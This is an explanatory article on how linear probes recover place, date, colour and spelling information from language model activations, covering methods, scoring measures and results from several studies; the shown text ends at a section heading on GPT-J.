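# How well linear probes recover colour, letters and other attributes from language models, and how the choice of categories affects the result

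## What does a linear probe measure, and what did it find for places and dates?

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the numbers inside a neural network, without changing the network itself. With a language model, the researcher feeds in a name such as "Cairo", records the numbers the model computes partway through, and fits an equation that predicts a latitude, a date or a colour from them. If the equation also works for names not used in the fitting, then the language model's internal numbers encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

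Probing belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to two groups that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings in 2015. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words it occurs with. The word "probe" appears in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

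*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the usual point of comparison for probes of facts about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark drew a recognisable world map from the internal numbers of Llama-2, a family of open-weight language models from Meta, and their probes recovered both places and dates well. How well probes recover the colour of an object, the letters of a word or other attributes is less settled, and the answer depends partly on the categories and labels the researcher chooses. In Belinkov's formal definition, a probe's score depends on the model and its training data, and also on the probe and the labelled examples used to train and test it.

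### From a name to a list of numbers

A language model does not take in words whole. It first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, works on one token's vector at a time. For token *i* at layer *ℓ*:

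$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the attention update and *m* is the MLP update. This running sum is the residual stream, and "activation" here means its value at one token and one layer. An activation is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and 8,192 numbers in the 70-billion-parameter model.

A name of four tokens has four activations at every layer, so the researcher has to pick one, usually the last. In models of this kind, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The activation at "Piet" therefore contains no information about "Mennea", while the activation at "nea" can contain information about the whole name.

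Geva and colleagues also found direct evidence for reading activations at the last token of a name. They converted activations in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, into lists of the 50 vocabulary tokens they most favoured, and measured what share of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Most of the increase came from MLPs in the early layers. Averaging the starting vectors of the name's tokens gave a share of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

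*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) identified the same token position with a different method, which garbled the input and then restored single activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 factual statements, the last token of the subject was one site with a strong effect, and MLPs mattered more there than attention (an average effect of 6.6% against 1.6%).

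### Fitting the probe

The researcher runs *n* names through the model and saves the last-token activation at every layer. Each layer's activations form a table *A*, with one row per name and one column per number in the activation. A second table, *Y*, holds the true answers, such as latitude and longitude.

The next step is to split the items into a training set and a held-out set. A purely random split can leak information between the two. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator in the same set, because a probe could otherwise link the creator's name to a date in the training set and predict that date for the held-out works. They did the same for buildings in a single New York City complex, such as a university.

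For a numerical target the standard tool is ridge regression. It finds the table of weights *W* that minimises

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

and the solution has a closed form, $(A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$. The first term is the squared error on the training items. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions (if the probe has an intercept) move towards the training average.

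The penalty matters because a probe on the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 weights for latitude alone. With fewer training names than weights, unpenalised regression can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, and learn nothing that carries over to new names. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe that merely overfits a large number of features gives meaningless readings. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation within the training set, fitting the probe on one part with a range of values and checking each value on the rest. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000.

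When the target is a category, such as "red" or "begins with B", a linear classifier takes the place of the regression. It computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where *h* is the activation and *b* a list of constants. Training lowers the cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability the classifier gives to the right category. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

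A researcher must also choose which layer to probe. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers. If a researcher scores a probe at each layer on the held-out items and reports the best score, that score will be somewhat too high, because the same items were used to choose the layer. The inflation is small with thousands of held-out items but can be serious with a few dozen. One safe procedure is to choose the layer using validation items taken from the training set. Barenholtz did this and chose layer 24 for both places and historical figures in Llama-2-7B. Another is to fix the same relative depth for all models. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted results for every layer and gave their main table at 60% of the model's depth.

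### What the score means

For numbers the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The top of the fraction adds up the squared errors of the probe. The bottom adds up the squared errors of a lazy rival that gives every item the mean. Suppose that a probe has predicted the latitudes of five held-out cities (the predictions are invented):

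| City | True latitude | Predicted | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean, 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | −1 | 10 | 121 | 1,369 |
| Cairo | 30 | 35 | 25 | 36 |
| Rome | 42 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Paris | 49 | 45 | 16 | 169 |
| Oslo | 60 | 52 | 64 | 576 |
| Sum | | | 230 | 2,186 |

R² is 1 − 230/2,186, or 0.89. Suppose the probe made errors of exactly the same sizes on Madrid, Rome, Paris, Berlin and Copenhagen. Their latitudes run only from 40 to 56, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 190, so R² would be 1 − 230/190, or −0.21. It falls because these cities lie closer together, which makes guessing their mean latitude every time more accurate. R² therefore depends on the items as well as the probe, and comparing it between two attributes also means comparing two collections of items.

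Classification accuracy, the share of items put in the right category, is on a different scale from R². Three of the five cities in the table are in Europe, so a classifier that always answers "Europe" scores 0.6 for continent without using the activations. The equivalent strategy for latitude, always predicting the mean, scores an R² of 0. The accuracy of guessing also depends on the number of categories and their sizes. It is 0.5 for two equal categories and about 0.04 for 26. Unlike R², accuracy gives no partial credit for a near miss. An accuracy of 0.8 for colour is therefore not equivalent to an R² of 0.8 for latitude, and the two numbers alone don't show which result is better.

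A simple description of the input can be enough to reach an R² of 0.6. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that such a description achieves. For place names, the description is spelling, which can contain strong clues to location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg counted the runs of two to four characters in each name and trained regressors on the counts, without using a language model. On Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, spelling alone reached an R² of 0.61.

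### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets. Three cover places in the world, the contiguous United States and New York City. The other three cover dated items: historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They filtered most of the datasets to favour well-known items. For example, the world places come from Wikipedia articles with at least 5,000 page views in three years, and the historical figures are the 350 most famous people to die in each decade. This filtering makes high scores more likely, because a model is unlikely to encode the location of a village that was absent from its training data.

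The table gives R² on held-out items for the three Llama-2 models, with Garg's spelling floor beside them.

| Dataset | Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
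| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

The basic result is reproducible. Barenholtz extracted fresh activations from Llama-2-7B and got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death.

Scores vary more within geography than between places and dates, so it is too broad to say that probes recover geography. Probes clearly fail on New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark expected a low score there because most of the entries are obscure, but they took the largest model's better score as a hint that big enough models could form maps of single cities. Garg's floor, the score achieved from spelling, weakens that hint. The 7B model scores below the floor, and the 70B model scores within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and a larger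 model may just make better use of such cues.

Elsewhere the probes score well above the floor. Garg expresses this as the share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score that the probe covers. For world places in the 7B model, that share is (0.88 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.70. The highest share is 0.86, for the release dates of songs, films and books in the 70B model, even though their raw R² is lower than that for world places. For headlines in the 7B model, the share is only 0.21. These shares are approximate, since a better spelling model would raise the floor and nobody knows the true ceiling. They still show that a higher raw R² does not always mean the model adds more beyond spelling.

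Gurnee and Tegmark found that in nearly every case R² rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Barenholtz reports R² at layer 0, where, before any attention, the activation is only the starting vector of the name's last token. For Llama-2-7B, it is 0.49 for latitude and 0.31 for year of death, compared with 0.88 and 0.78 at the selected layer. Some of this rise must come from combining the name's tokens, but averaging all their starting vectors brings the scores only to 0.53 and 0.52. Most of the rise therefore comes from other processing in the layers, which fits the early enrichment that Geva and colleagues had found at the same token.

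This levelling-off differs from what Alain and Bengio saw in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, where probe error fell almost without interruption up to the last layers, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31. But their probe was predicting the labels that ResNet-50 was trained to produce, whereas Llama-2 is trained to predict the next token, and latitude is at most a means to that. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the layer-by-layer method to language models tuned for locating places, where the later layers gave the most precise coordinates. Its probe was nonlinear, so the comparison is loose, but the best layer probably depends on what the model was trained for, and a layer that suits latitude may not suit spelling.

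Larger Llama-2 models did better on all six datasets. Between 7B and 70B parameters, the score rose by 0.03 for world places, where it was already high, and by 0.18 for headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, an older family with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that it scored much lower. They suspected this was because Pythia was trained on less data, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

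### How far the finding goes

Gurnee and Tegmark also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 neurons, which can pick up curved relationships as well as straight ones. In the 7B model, the score rose slightly for world places, from 0.881 to 0.897, and fell for headlines, from 0.564 to 0.467. A linear probe therefore loses very little. This was not obvious beforehand, because earlier evidence for linear structure had almost always concerned yes-or-no features or categories.

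Asking the model for the latitude and longitude of a place, rather than giving only its name, changed the scores little or not at all. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them noticeably, and so did writing the name in capitals, though by less. The last token is a sound default position for reading names, but for headlines, the activation at a full stop added after the headline worked better than the activation at the last word.

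A harder test keeps a whole country, state, borough or period out of the probe's training set. It is scored by proximity error, the share of other items whose predictions land closer to an item's true position than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the 7B model, the error for world places rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when their country was left out of training. Leaving out a century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.129 to 0.133, but leaving out a New York borough raised the error there to 0.473, close to guessing. Predictions for a missing country tended to fall in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The paper calls this weak evidence that the model itself holds the features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. It also acknowledges that simpler features, such as country membership, could account for part of the score.

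None of this establishes that the model uses the information. A probe is a separate model, fitted afterwards, and it may extract information that the network doesn't rely on. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method. To address it, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. For one song, one film and one book, they gave the model a sentence that stopped after "was written in 19" and set this neuron to a range of values. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. This is causal evidence, but it is on a very small scale and covers one time neuron rather than the full map.

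Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time, and that these are shared across kinds of entity, such as cities and lakes. They also concluded that these representations are basic ingredients of a "world model", an internal model of how things are arranged outside the text, and conjectured that they contribute to a fuller causal model. Ruder's newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* found the map attractive but unsurprising, since older and much smaller models already encoded geography. Barenholtz later showed that a fair part of this geography can be recovered even from static word embeddings.

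*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses the release dates and the US places, searching layer 16 of Llama-2-7B for curved shapes on which they might lie. But latitude and year are unusually convenient targets. Each is a number with a natural order and distance, the labels are undisputed, and tens of thousands of well-known names have one. Neighbouring places also tend to appear in similar texts, as do people of the same period. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives map-like and line-like shapes in word embeddings from such regularities, and mentions that others have reported similar structure for colour, temperature and age.

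Many attributes have no equivalent of a map or timeline. Colour has an order of sorts, but one object can have several colours and people disagree about the labels. There is no meaningful distance between the third and fourth letters of a name, and the model receives tokens rather than separate letters. Belinkov notes that researchers commonly take a low probe score to mean that a property is absent from the activations or unusable there. Drawing that conclusion for colour or spelling first requires knowing whether the method works as well for such attributes as it does for latitude.

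## How well can colour be recovered?

Studies of colour in language models often merge two questions. The first is whether the activations for colour words such as "red", "orange" and "teal" are related in the same way as the colours people see, with orange between red and yellow, and teal between blue and green. The second is whether the activations for object words contain the objects' colours, for example that bananas are yellow. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it could learn from paint catalogues that teal is a bluish green without learning the colour of any fruit.

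### Colour words and perceived colours

To probe for colour in the same way as latitude, a researcher needs coordinates. Screens use RGB, the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. Distances in RGB match human vision poorly, since a step of the same size can be obvious in one region and hard to see in another. CIELAB is a colour space whose designers tried to fix this. Its three coordinates are lightness (*L\**, from black at 0 to white at 100), a green-to-red axis (*a\**) and a blue-to-yellow axis (*b\**). The paint colour saffron yellow is (246, 169, 80) in RGB and about (75, 21, 56) in CIELAB, which means that it is fairly light, slightly red and strongly yellow. In the simplest version, the perceived difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them:

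$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

A colour word doesn't have one exact position in this space, because "red" covers many shades and people disagree about where it ends. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used data from 51 American English speakers who had named 330 Munsell chips (standard samples of known colour). They located each of 18 single-word colour terms using the CIELAB coordinates of the chips that speakers had matched with it. The models they tested included BERT and RoBERTa, text-only models that, unlike Llama-2, process the words on both sides of a token.

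Abdou and colleagues compared the models with CIELAB in two ways. The first, representational similarity analysis (RSA), requires no training. It measures the distance between every pair of terms in the model (153 pairs for 18 terms), does the same in CIELAB, and correlates the two sets of distances. The correlation is high if, for example, "red" is close to "orange" and far from "blue" in both spaces. RSA compares whole activations, so if colour occupies only a few directions among a thousand, other differences between the words, such as how common they are, can obscure the colour structure.

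A linear mapping can find those few directions. Abdou and colleagues fitted a regression from activations to CIELAB coordinates with a LASSO penalty, which penalises the absolute size of each weight and so sets many weights to exactly zero. But overfitting is a serious risk with only 18 colour words and about a thousand numbers per activation. They therefore reported selectivity, the probe's score on the true colours minus its score when the same words are randomly assigned other colours. A probe that fits any labels equally well has a selectivity of zero.

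Both methods showed a significant correspondence between the text-only models and perceived colour. The linear result is hard to compare with the results for places because it is measured by selectivity rather than R². The paper also gives only the maximum and mean selectivity over the layers, so it has no middle-layer figure to compare with the R² of 0.88 for world places in Llama-2-7B.

Warm colours, such as red and yellow, also lined up with CIELAB better on average than cool ones, such as green and blue, although the paper plots the gap without giving a single number for it. Abdou and colleagues connected this to research showing that languages communicate warm colours more efficiently. They also found that part of the difference was associated with how people use the words, including their grammatical roles and how often they occur in fixed phrases such as "red tape". A colour probe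 may therefore score worse on blue because of how people use colour words in English, even if the model represents blue and red equally well in some other sense.

### An R² for colour names

*The Shades of Meaning*, a Stanford student project by Xu and Chung, provides a more comparable number. They collected 2,054 colour names with known RGB values, trained a regularised linear regression on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Their baseline was GloVe, a set of static word embeddings.

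| Input to the probe | R² on held-out colour names |
|---|---|
| GloVe static embeddings | 0.595 |
| Mistral-7B, name in context | 0.597 |
| Mistral-7B, name alone | 0.519 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.554 |
| Shuffled labels (two runs) | −0.37 and −0.45 |

The negative scores for shuffled labels show that the probe can't reach 0.6 just by having many weights. The two best rows differ by only 0.002, which could easily be noise with about 410 held-out names, so these results give no sign that Mistral-7B adds anything to what GloVe has learned from which words occur together. Only the much larger Llama-3-70B beat GloVe. For geography, by contrast, the layers of Llama-2-7B raised the R² for latitude from about 0.5 in the static starting vectors to 0.88.

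The scores of 0.60 for colour and 0.88 for latitude are not a fair comparison of how well language models encode the two. Xu and Chung probed only the final layer, which feeds the prediction of the next token and where other studies find colour structure at its weakest. They also had only about 1,640 colour names for training, compared with tens of thousands of places for latitude. Colour names are also vague, and no reader can infer the exact shade a manufacturer has given an obscure one. When Xu and Chung guessed the colours of ten of the names themselves, their R² values were 0.56 and −0.03, which suggests, though the sample is tiny, that a perfect score is unattainable. The highest achievable score for latitude is much closer to perfect because a city has one correct latitude.

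The result also depends on the language of the colour names. For Mistral-7B in context, the R² was 0.43 for Chinese names. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.49 for Chinese names and 0.27 for Japanese ones. Fugaku-LLM, which was trained mostly on Japanese, also scored 0.27 on Japanese names, but reached 0.60 on English ones.

### Can a model extend a colour map?

If a model has learned how colours relate to each other, it should be able to work out the rest from a few labelled colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with prompts, without reading any activations. Each prompt gave the RGB codes and names of the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and 57 others from one region, such as shades of red. It then gave the code of a colour from elsewhere, such as navy blue, for the model to name. The full set had 367 colours.

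Tables of RGB codes are common on the web, so a model could have memorised them. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives every name a new code but keeps the distances between colours. They also ran a control that assigned names to codes at random, which does not preserve those distances.

| Model | Score | Original codes | Rotated | Random |
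|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | Top answer correct | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Top answer correct | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | One of top three correct | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

GPT-3's top answer was right more than 40% of the time according to the paper's text, but only 23% according to its table of results. Random guessing among the 367 colour names would be right less than 1% of the time. GPT-3's wrong answers were also fairly close. Its answers were on average 96 RGB units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a randomly chosen colour name.

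Rotation barely lowered GPT-3's scores, which rules out memorised codes as the main explanation. *Representation in large language models*, a 2025 paper, presents a learned representation of colour space as the natural alternative. A simpler possibility is that the model finds the labelled code nearest to the new one and copies its name. This could score points because the scoring accepts part of a name, so "blue" counts as correct for "navy blue", and "blue" is always among the examples in the prompt. The strategy works just as well after a rotation and fails when the codes are random, which matches the pattern in the table. It can't fully explain the results, because Patel and Pavlick also scored exact matches, which don't accept "blue" for "navy blue", and found lower scores with the same trends. But the evidence for an internal colour map is still weaker than the rotation test suggests,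 and testing only the model's answers can't show which layer would contain such a map.

### Where in the model is the colour structure?

Two studies from 2026 follow colour through the layers of open-weight models. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, give the more detailed numbers. Their main dataset has 8,521 descriptions of colours in ten languages, such as "dark green" and "dull teal", each with CIELAB coordinates. They average the activations over all tokens of a description and compare them with CIELAB by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA. CKA first turns every distance *D* into a similarity

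$$K_{ij} = \exp(-D_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma^2)$$

where σ is set from the median distance. It does this for the model and for CIELAB, centres both tables of similarities, scales them to the same overall size, and multiplies them entry by entry. The sum of the products is the score. It is 1 when the two tables are the same and near 0 for shuffled colours.

The table below shows CKA scores for English descriptions with and without a basic colour term, such as "red" or "brown". The last column gives the best accuracy of a linear probe that classifies descriptions in all ten languages as warm or cool.

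| Model (layers) | CKA peak, with basic term | CKA at last layer, with basic term | CKA peak, without basic term | Warm/cool accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 95.0% (layer 4) |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 96.7% (layer 6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 90.8% (layer 2) |

When the description contains a basic colour term, CKA is highest at layer 0 or 1 in every model. Loyola and colleagues report weak alignment that peaks in "intermediate layers" and then collapses. The collapse is clear, but these peaks are too early to call intermediate. At layer 0 the average contains only the tokens' starting vectors, so the structure that CKA finds is mostly a property of the vocabulary. This fits the tie between Mistral-7B and GloVe. The low scores for descriptions without basic terms also suggest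 that the layers do little to link "shark skin" to grey.

The warm/cool probes peak later than CKA, but still early, at layer 6 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Across all six of the study's colour tasks, the best layers were 2 to 10. The scores are excellent, but the task is easy, because about 62% of the English descriptions contain a basic colour term and a probe can get most of them right by learning whether words like "red" and "blue" are warm or cool. The paper's 50% chance level assumes that warm and cool descriptions are equally common. Exact coordinates are much harder to predict, and neither the 96.7% nor the CKA scores show how well a linear regression would predict them at a middle layer.

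A linear probe can separate warm from cool colours almost perfectly even when the model's CKA score is well below 0.5. This is because CKA, like RSA, compares whole activations, while the probe needs only one direction that separates the two categories. A low CKA score shows that perceived colour doesn't dominate the geometry of the activations, but it isn't evidence that a linear probe would fail.

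Loyola and colleagues also argue that alignment predicts how well the probes do. Their main example is a correlation of 0.70 across layers between CKA and warm/cool accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, on a second dataset with more figurative names. Other alignment measures gave correlations as high as 0.96. But only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed between alignment measures and tasks were significant. About 5% would be significant by chance even with no relationship, so the evidence for a general link is weak.

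Sample size and token choice also affect the scores. Gemma-2-2B had a peak CKA of about 0.20 on up to 1,000 English descriptions but 0.26 on samples of 122. Researchers usually read only the last token for names of places and people. Doing the same for colour descriptions cut the peak in Mistral-7B from 0.22 to 0.04 but raised it in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.21 to 0.24. A poor result for colour descriptions at the last token may therefore only mean that the researcher read the wrong token.

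Loyola and colleagues also measured how well each model's similarity tables for the same colours agreed across languages. At layer 0 the agreement was between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on the model, far above the agreement with CIELAB. They conclude that the models learn a colour geometry that is shared across languages and comes from how people write about colours rather than how colours look. They also suggest that word pieces shared between languages could account for some of the agreement at layer 0.

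Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found a later peak. They measured the distances between colours' activations at every layer of four models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B), without using a probe, and drew a two-dimensional map from those distances. They then compared the distances and the map with versions based on people's judgements of how similar colours are. In Llama-3-8B the colours formed a ring much like the colour wheel. The match with human judgements was poor in the first layers, best in the early-middle layers and poor again towards the end, except that it improved briefly in the deeper layers of Qwen-3-4B. The paper reports these results as curves over the layers, without a table of scores, so there is no middle-layer number to compare with an R².

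The difference in depth probably comes from the input. Singh and Chopra's prompts contained hex codes instead of colour words. A hex code writes the three RGB values in base 16, so #9B081A means 155 red, 8 green and 26 blue. They read the activation at the last token, whose starting vector can't contain the whole code, so the model has to combine several tokens before any colour structure can appear. The starting vector for "red" already contains most of the colour information. The hex-code result is good evidence that these models can turn numbers into something like a colour wheel. It is weaker evidence of what they have learned from colour words, since the code already specifies the colour exactly.

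### Does "banana" contain yellow?

Object colour is harder to recover, partly because the labels are worse. A banana is green, then yellow, then brown. A watermelon is green outside and red inside, and a car can be almost any colour. If each object has only one label, a probe that puts probability on both green and yellow for bananas can lose accuracy even though both colours are correct. Some names also contain a colour word, so a probe could get "blackberry" right from its spelling.

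The other difficulty is reporting bias, the tendency of people not to write down what everyone knows. Writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow, but more reason to mention that one is green or black. The colours that occur next to "banana" in text therefore may not match the colours bananas usually have. Abdou and colleagues cite Shwartz and Choi (2020) on this problem. The bias matters much less for the relations between colour words, which don't depend on anyone stating the colour of a particular thing. According to *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models*, a post by the translation company RWS, Paik and colleagues (2021) concluded that text-based models do not represent the true colours of objects. Abdou and colleagues' favourable result from the same year is compatible with this, because it concerns colour terms rather than objects.

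Language models can learn object colours despite reporting bias, because children's books, encyclopaedias and recipes state obvious colours and a large model is trained on many such texts. The benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) relies on a model's ability to name these colours. It covers five types of entity with several attributes each, including 563 physical objects with a colour, a size, a texture and a biological category. Huang, Wu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B at the last token of the object's name, in all 32 layers.

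RAVEL tests more than whether a probe can read an attribute. It looks for a part of the activation that controls one attribute and leaves the others alone. Suppose that a prompt asks for the colour of a banana. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about a strawberry, copies the supposed colour part of that activation into the banana's, and lets the model finish. If the answer changes to "red", the part has a causal effect on colour. The researcher then asks for the banana's texture after the same replacement, and this answer should stay as it was. The "Cause" score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the "Iso" score is the share in which the other attributes don't change. The final score is their average:

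$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

On entities absent from training, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%. Replacing only the part found by an adversarial linear probe, which looks for the directions whose removal most damages a classifier, scored 48.8%. The best method, which Huang and colleagues trained directly on such replacements and on leaving the other attributes intact, scored 60.1%. An intervention that changes nothing would score about 50%, because it would leave almost all the other attributes intact but almost never change the target. The linear probe did no better than this, so it did not find parts that control one attribute separately, even though such probes are a standard way to find where an attribute is readable.

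However, these percentages are averages over all five entity types, and colour is only one of the 23 attributes, which also include a city's country and a verb's past tense. Each percentage is also the best result from any layer. RAVEL's headline results therefore include neither a middle-layer figure nor a chance level for colour. The main results track only one attribute through the layers, the country of a city, which was best separated at layer 16, halfway through the model. It is unclear whether colour behaves the same way, because a city's country is a single, undisputed fact that writers often state.

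Huang and colleagues also generally keep only the cases that Llama-2-7B already answers correctly. This suits their purpose, because an intervention can't usefully change a colour that the model doesn't know. But it removes the objects that reporting bias would affect most. A high score for colour on this benchmark would show that the model stores the colours it knows in a separable form, but not how many objects' colours it knows.

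## How well can the letters of a word or name be recovered?

Spelling is a property of a word, whereas colour and latitude are properties of the thing the word names. A text about Cairo may mention Egypt, the Nile and the summer heat, which are evidence of the city's location but not of the first letter of its English name.

The model doesn't receive the letters either, only each token's number in the vocabulary. The number for "dog" doesn't indicate that the word contains a "d", so any information about spelling that a probe finds in the token's starting vector must come from what the model learned in training about how tokens occur in text.

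### Where is a name's first letter?

A tokeniser can cut the same word in different ways depending on what comes before it. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, give examples from the tokeniser of the GPT models:

| Text | Tokens | First letter of the word | First letter of the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dictionary" after a space | dictionary | d | d |
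| "dictionary" without a space | d + ictionary | d | i |
| "dictionaries" after a space | diction + aries | d | a |
| "dictionaries" without a space | d + iction + aries | d | a |
| "dicionary" (misspelt) without a space | d + icion + ary | d | a |

The word begins with "d" in all five rows, but the last token begins with "d" in only one. This matters because researchers usually take a name's activation from its last token, which for Pietro Mennea is "nea" rather than "Piet". At layer 0 that activation depends on "nea" alone, so it can encode the name's last letter but not its first.

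In later layers, attention can copy information from "Piet" to "nea", but that information may not include the first letter. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and Mennea's sport or nationality will usually help with that more than the letter P. Geva and colleagues found that the last token of a name gathers words related to the person. This is good evidence that the token carries facts about the person, but weak evidence about whether it carries the spelling.

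### Letters in the starting vectors

Most letter probes avoid this problem by working with single tokens. For each letter of the alphabet, Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe, a small nonlinear neural network, to decide from a token's starting vector whether the token contains that letter. Half the tokens in each dataset contained the letter. They put all forms of a word, such as "walk" and "walked", in the same set so that a probe couldn't succeed on one form by remembering another.

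The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of tokens with the letter that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here F1 runs from 0 to 100, and guessing scores about 50. As a control, Kaushal and Mahowald trained the same probes on random vectors.

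| Source of the vectors | Mean F1 over 26 letters | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (cased) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe (300 numbers per word) | 67.6 | 49.6 |

GloVe's static embeddings did as well as the final layer of Mistral-7B on colour names, but far worse than GPT-J on letters. The GloVe and GPT-J inputs are both single vectors with no context, but GPT-J's are longer, at 4,096 numbers, so some of the difference may come from vector length rather than better training.

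Rare letters were the easiest to recover in GPT-J. J, W, X, Q and Z all scored above 93, while U, A, O and E scored between 83 and 86. These figures are hard to reconcile with the mean of 93.7, because the highest score in the paper's chart of scores by letter is about 94. If four letters score 86 or less and the other 22 score about 94, the mean is at most about 93. One of the figures may come from a different run. Either way, even the worst letter scored far above chance.

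A letter's position in a token made little difference to how well the probes detected it. They found 95.2% of letters that came first and 94.5% of those that came second, and they still beat chance on letters ten or more places in. The probes only had to decide whether a token contained a letter, so these results don't show that the vectors encode position. But they are evidence against the explanation that the model learns spelling by picking up first letters from alphabetical lists. If such lists were the main source, the probes should detect first letters more reliably than later ones.

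Kaushal and Mahowald tested two other explanations, one of which is grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so if a vector marks a word as an adverb, the word probably contains a "y". Probes that received only grammatical and name categories scored 61.2 at best, so grammar explains a small part of the result. Grammar should help even less with names, since nearly all of them are proper nouns.

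The other explanation is that the model often receives the same word split into different tokens. It can make better predictions if it treats "dictionary" and "d + ictionary" alike, and learning which letters each token contains is a general way to do that. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like "dictionary", with its variants and misspellings, has more than 200 tokenisations in a sample of one large training corpus. They then trained small sets of static embeddings on text split with varying consistency. The probes scored 63.2 with GPT-J's normal tokenisation, 66.0 when 5% of the words were re-split at random, and 62.3 when 50% were. The effect is small and comes from much simpler models than GPT-J, but it was consistent across repeated runs.

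### Linear probes, and whether GPT-J uses what they find

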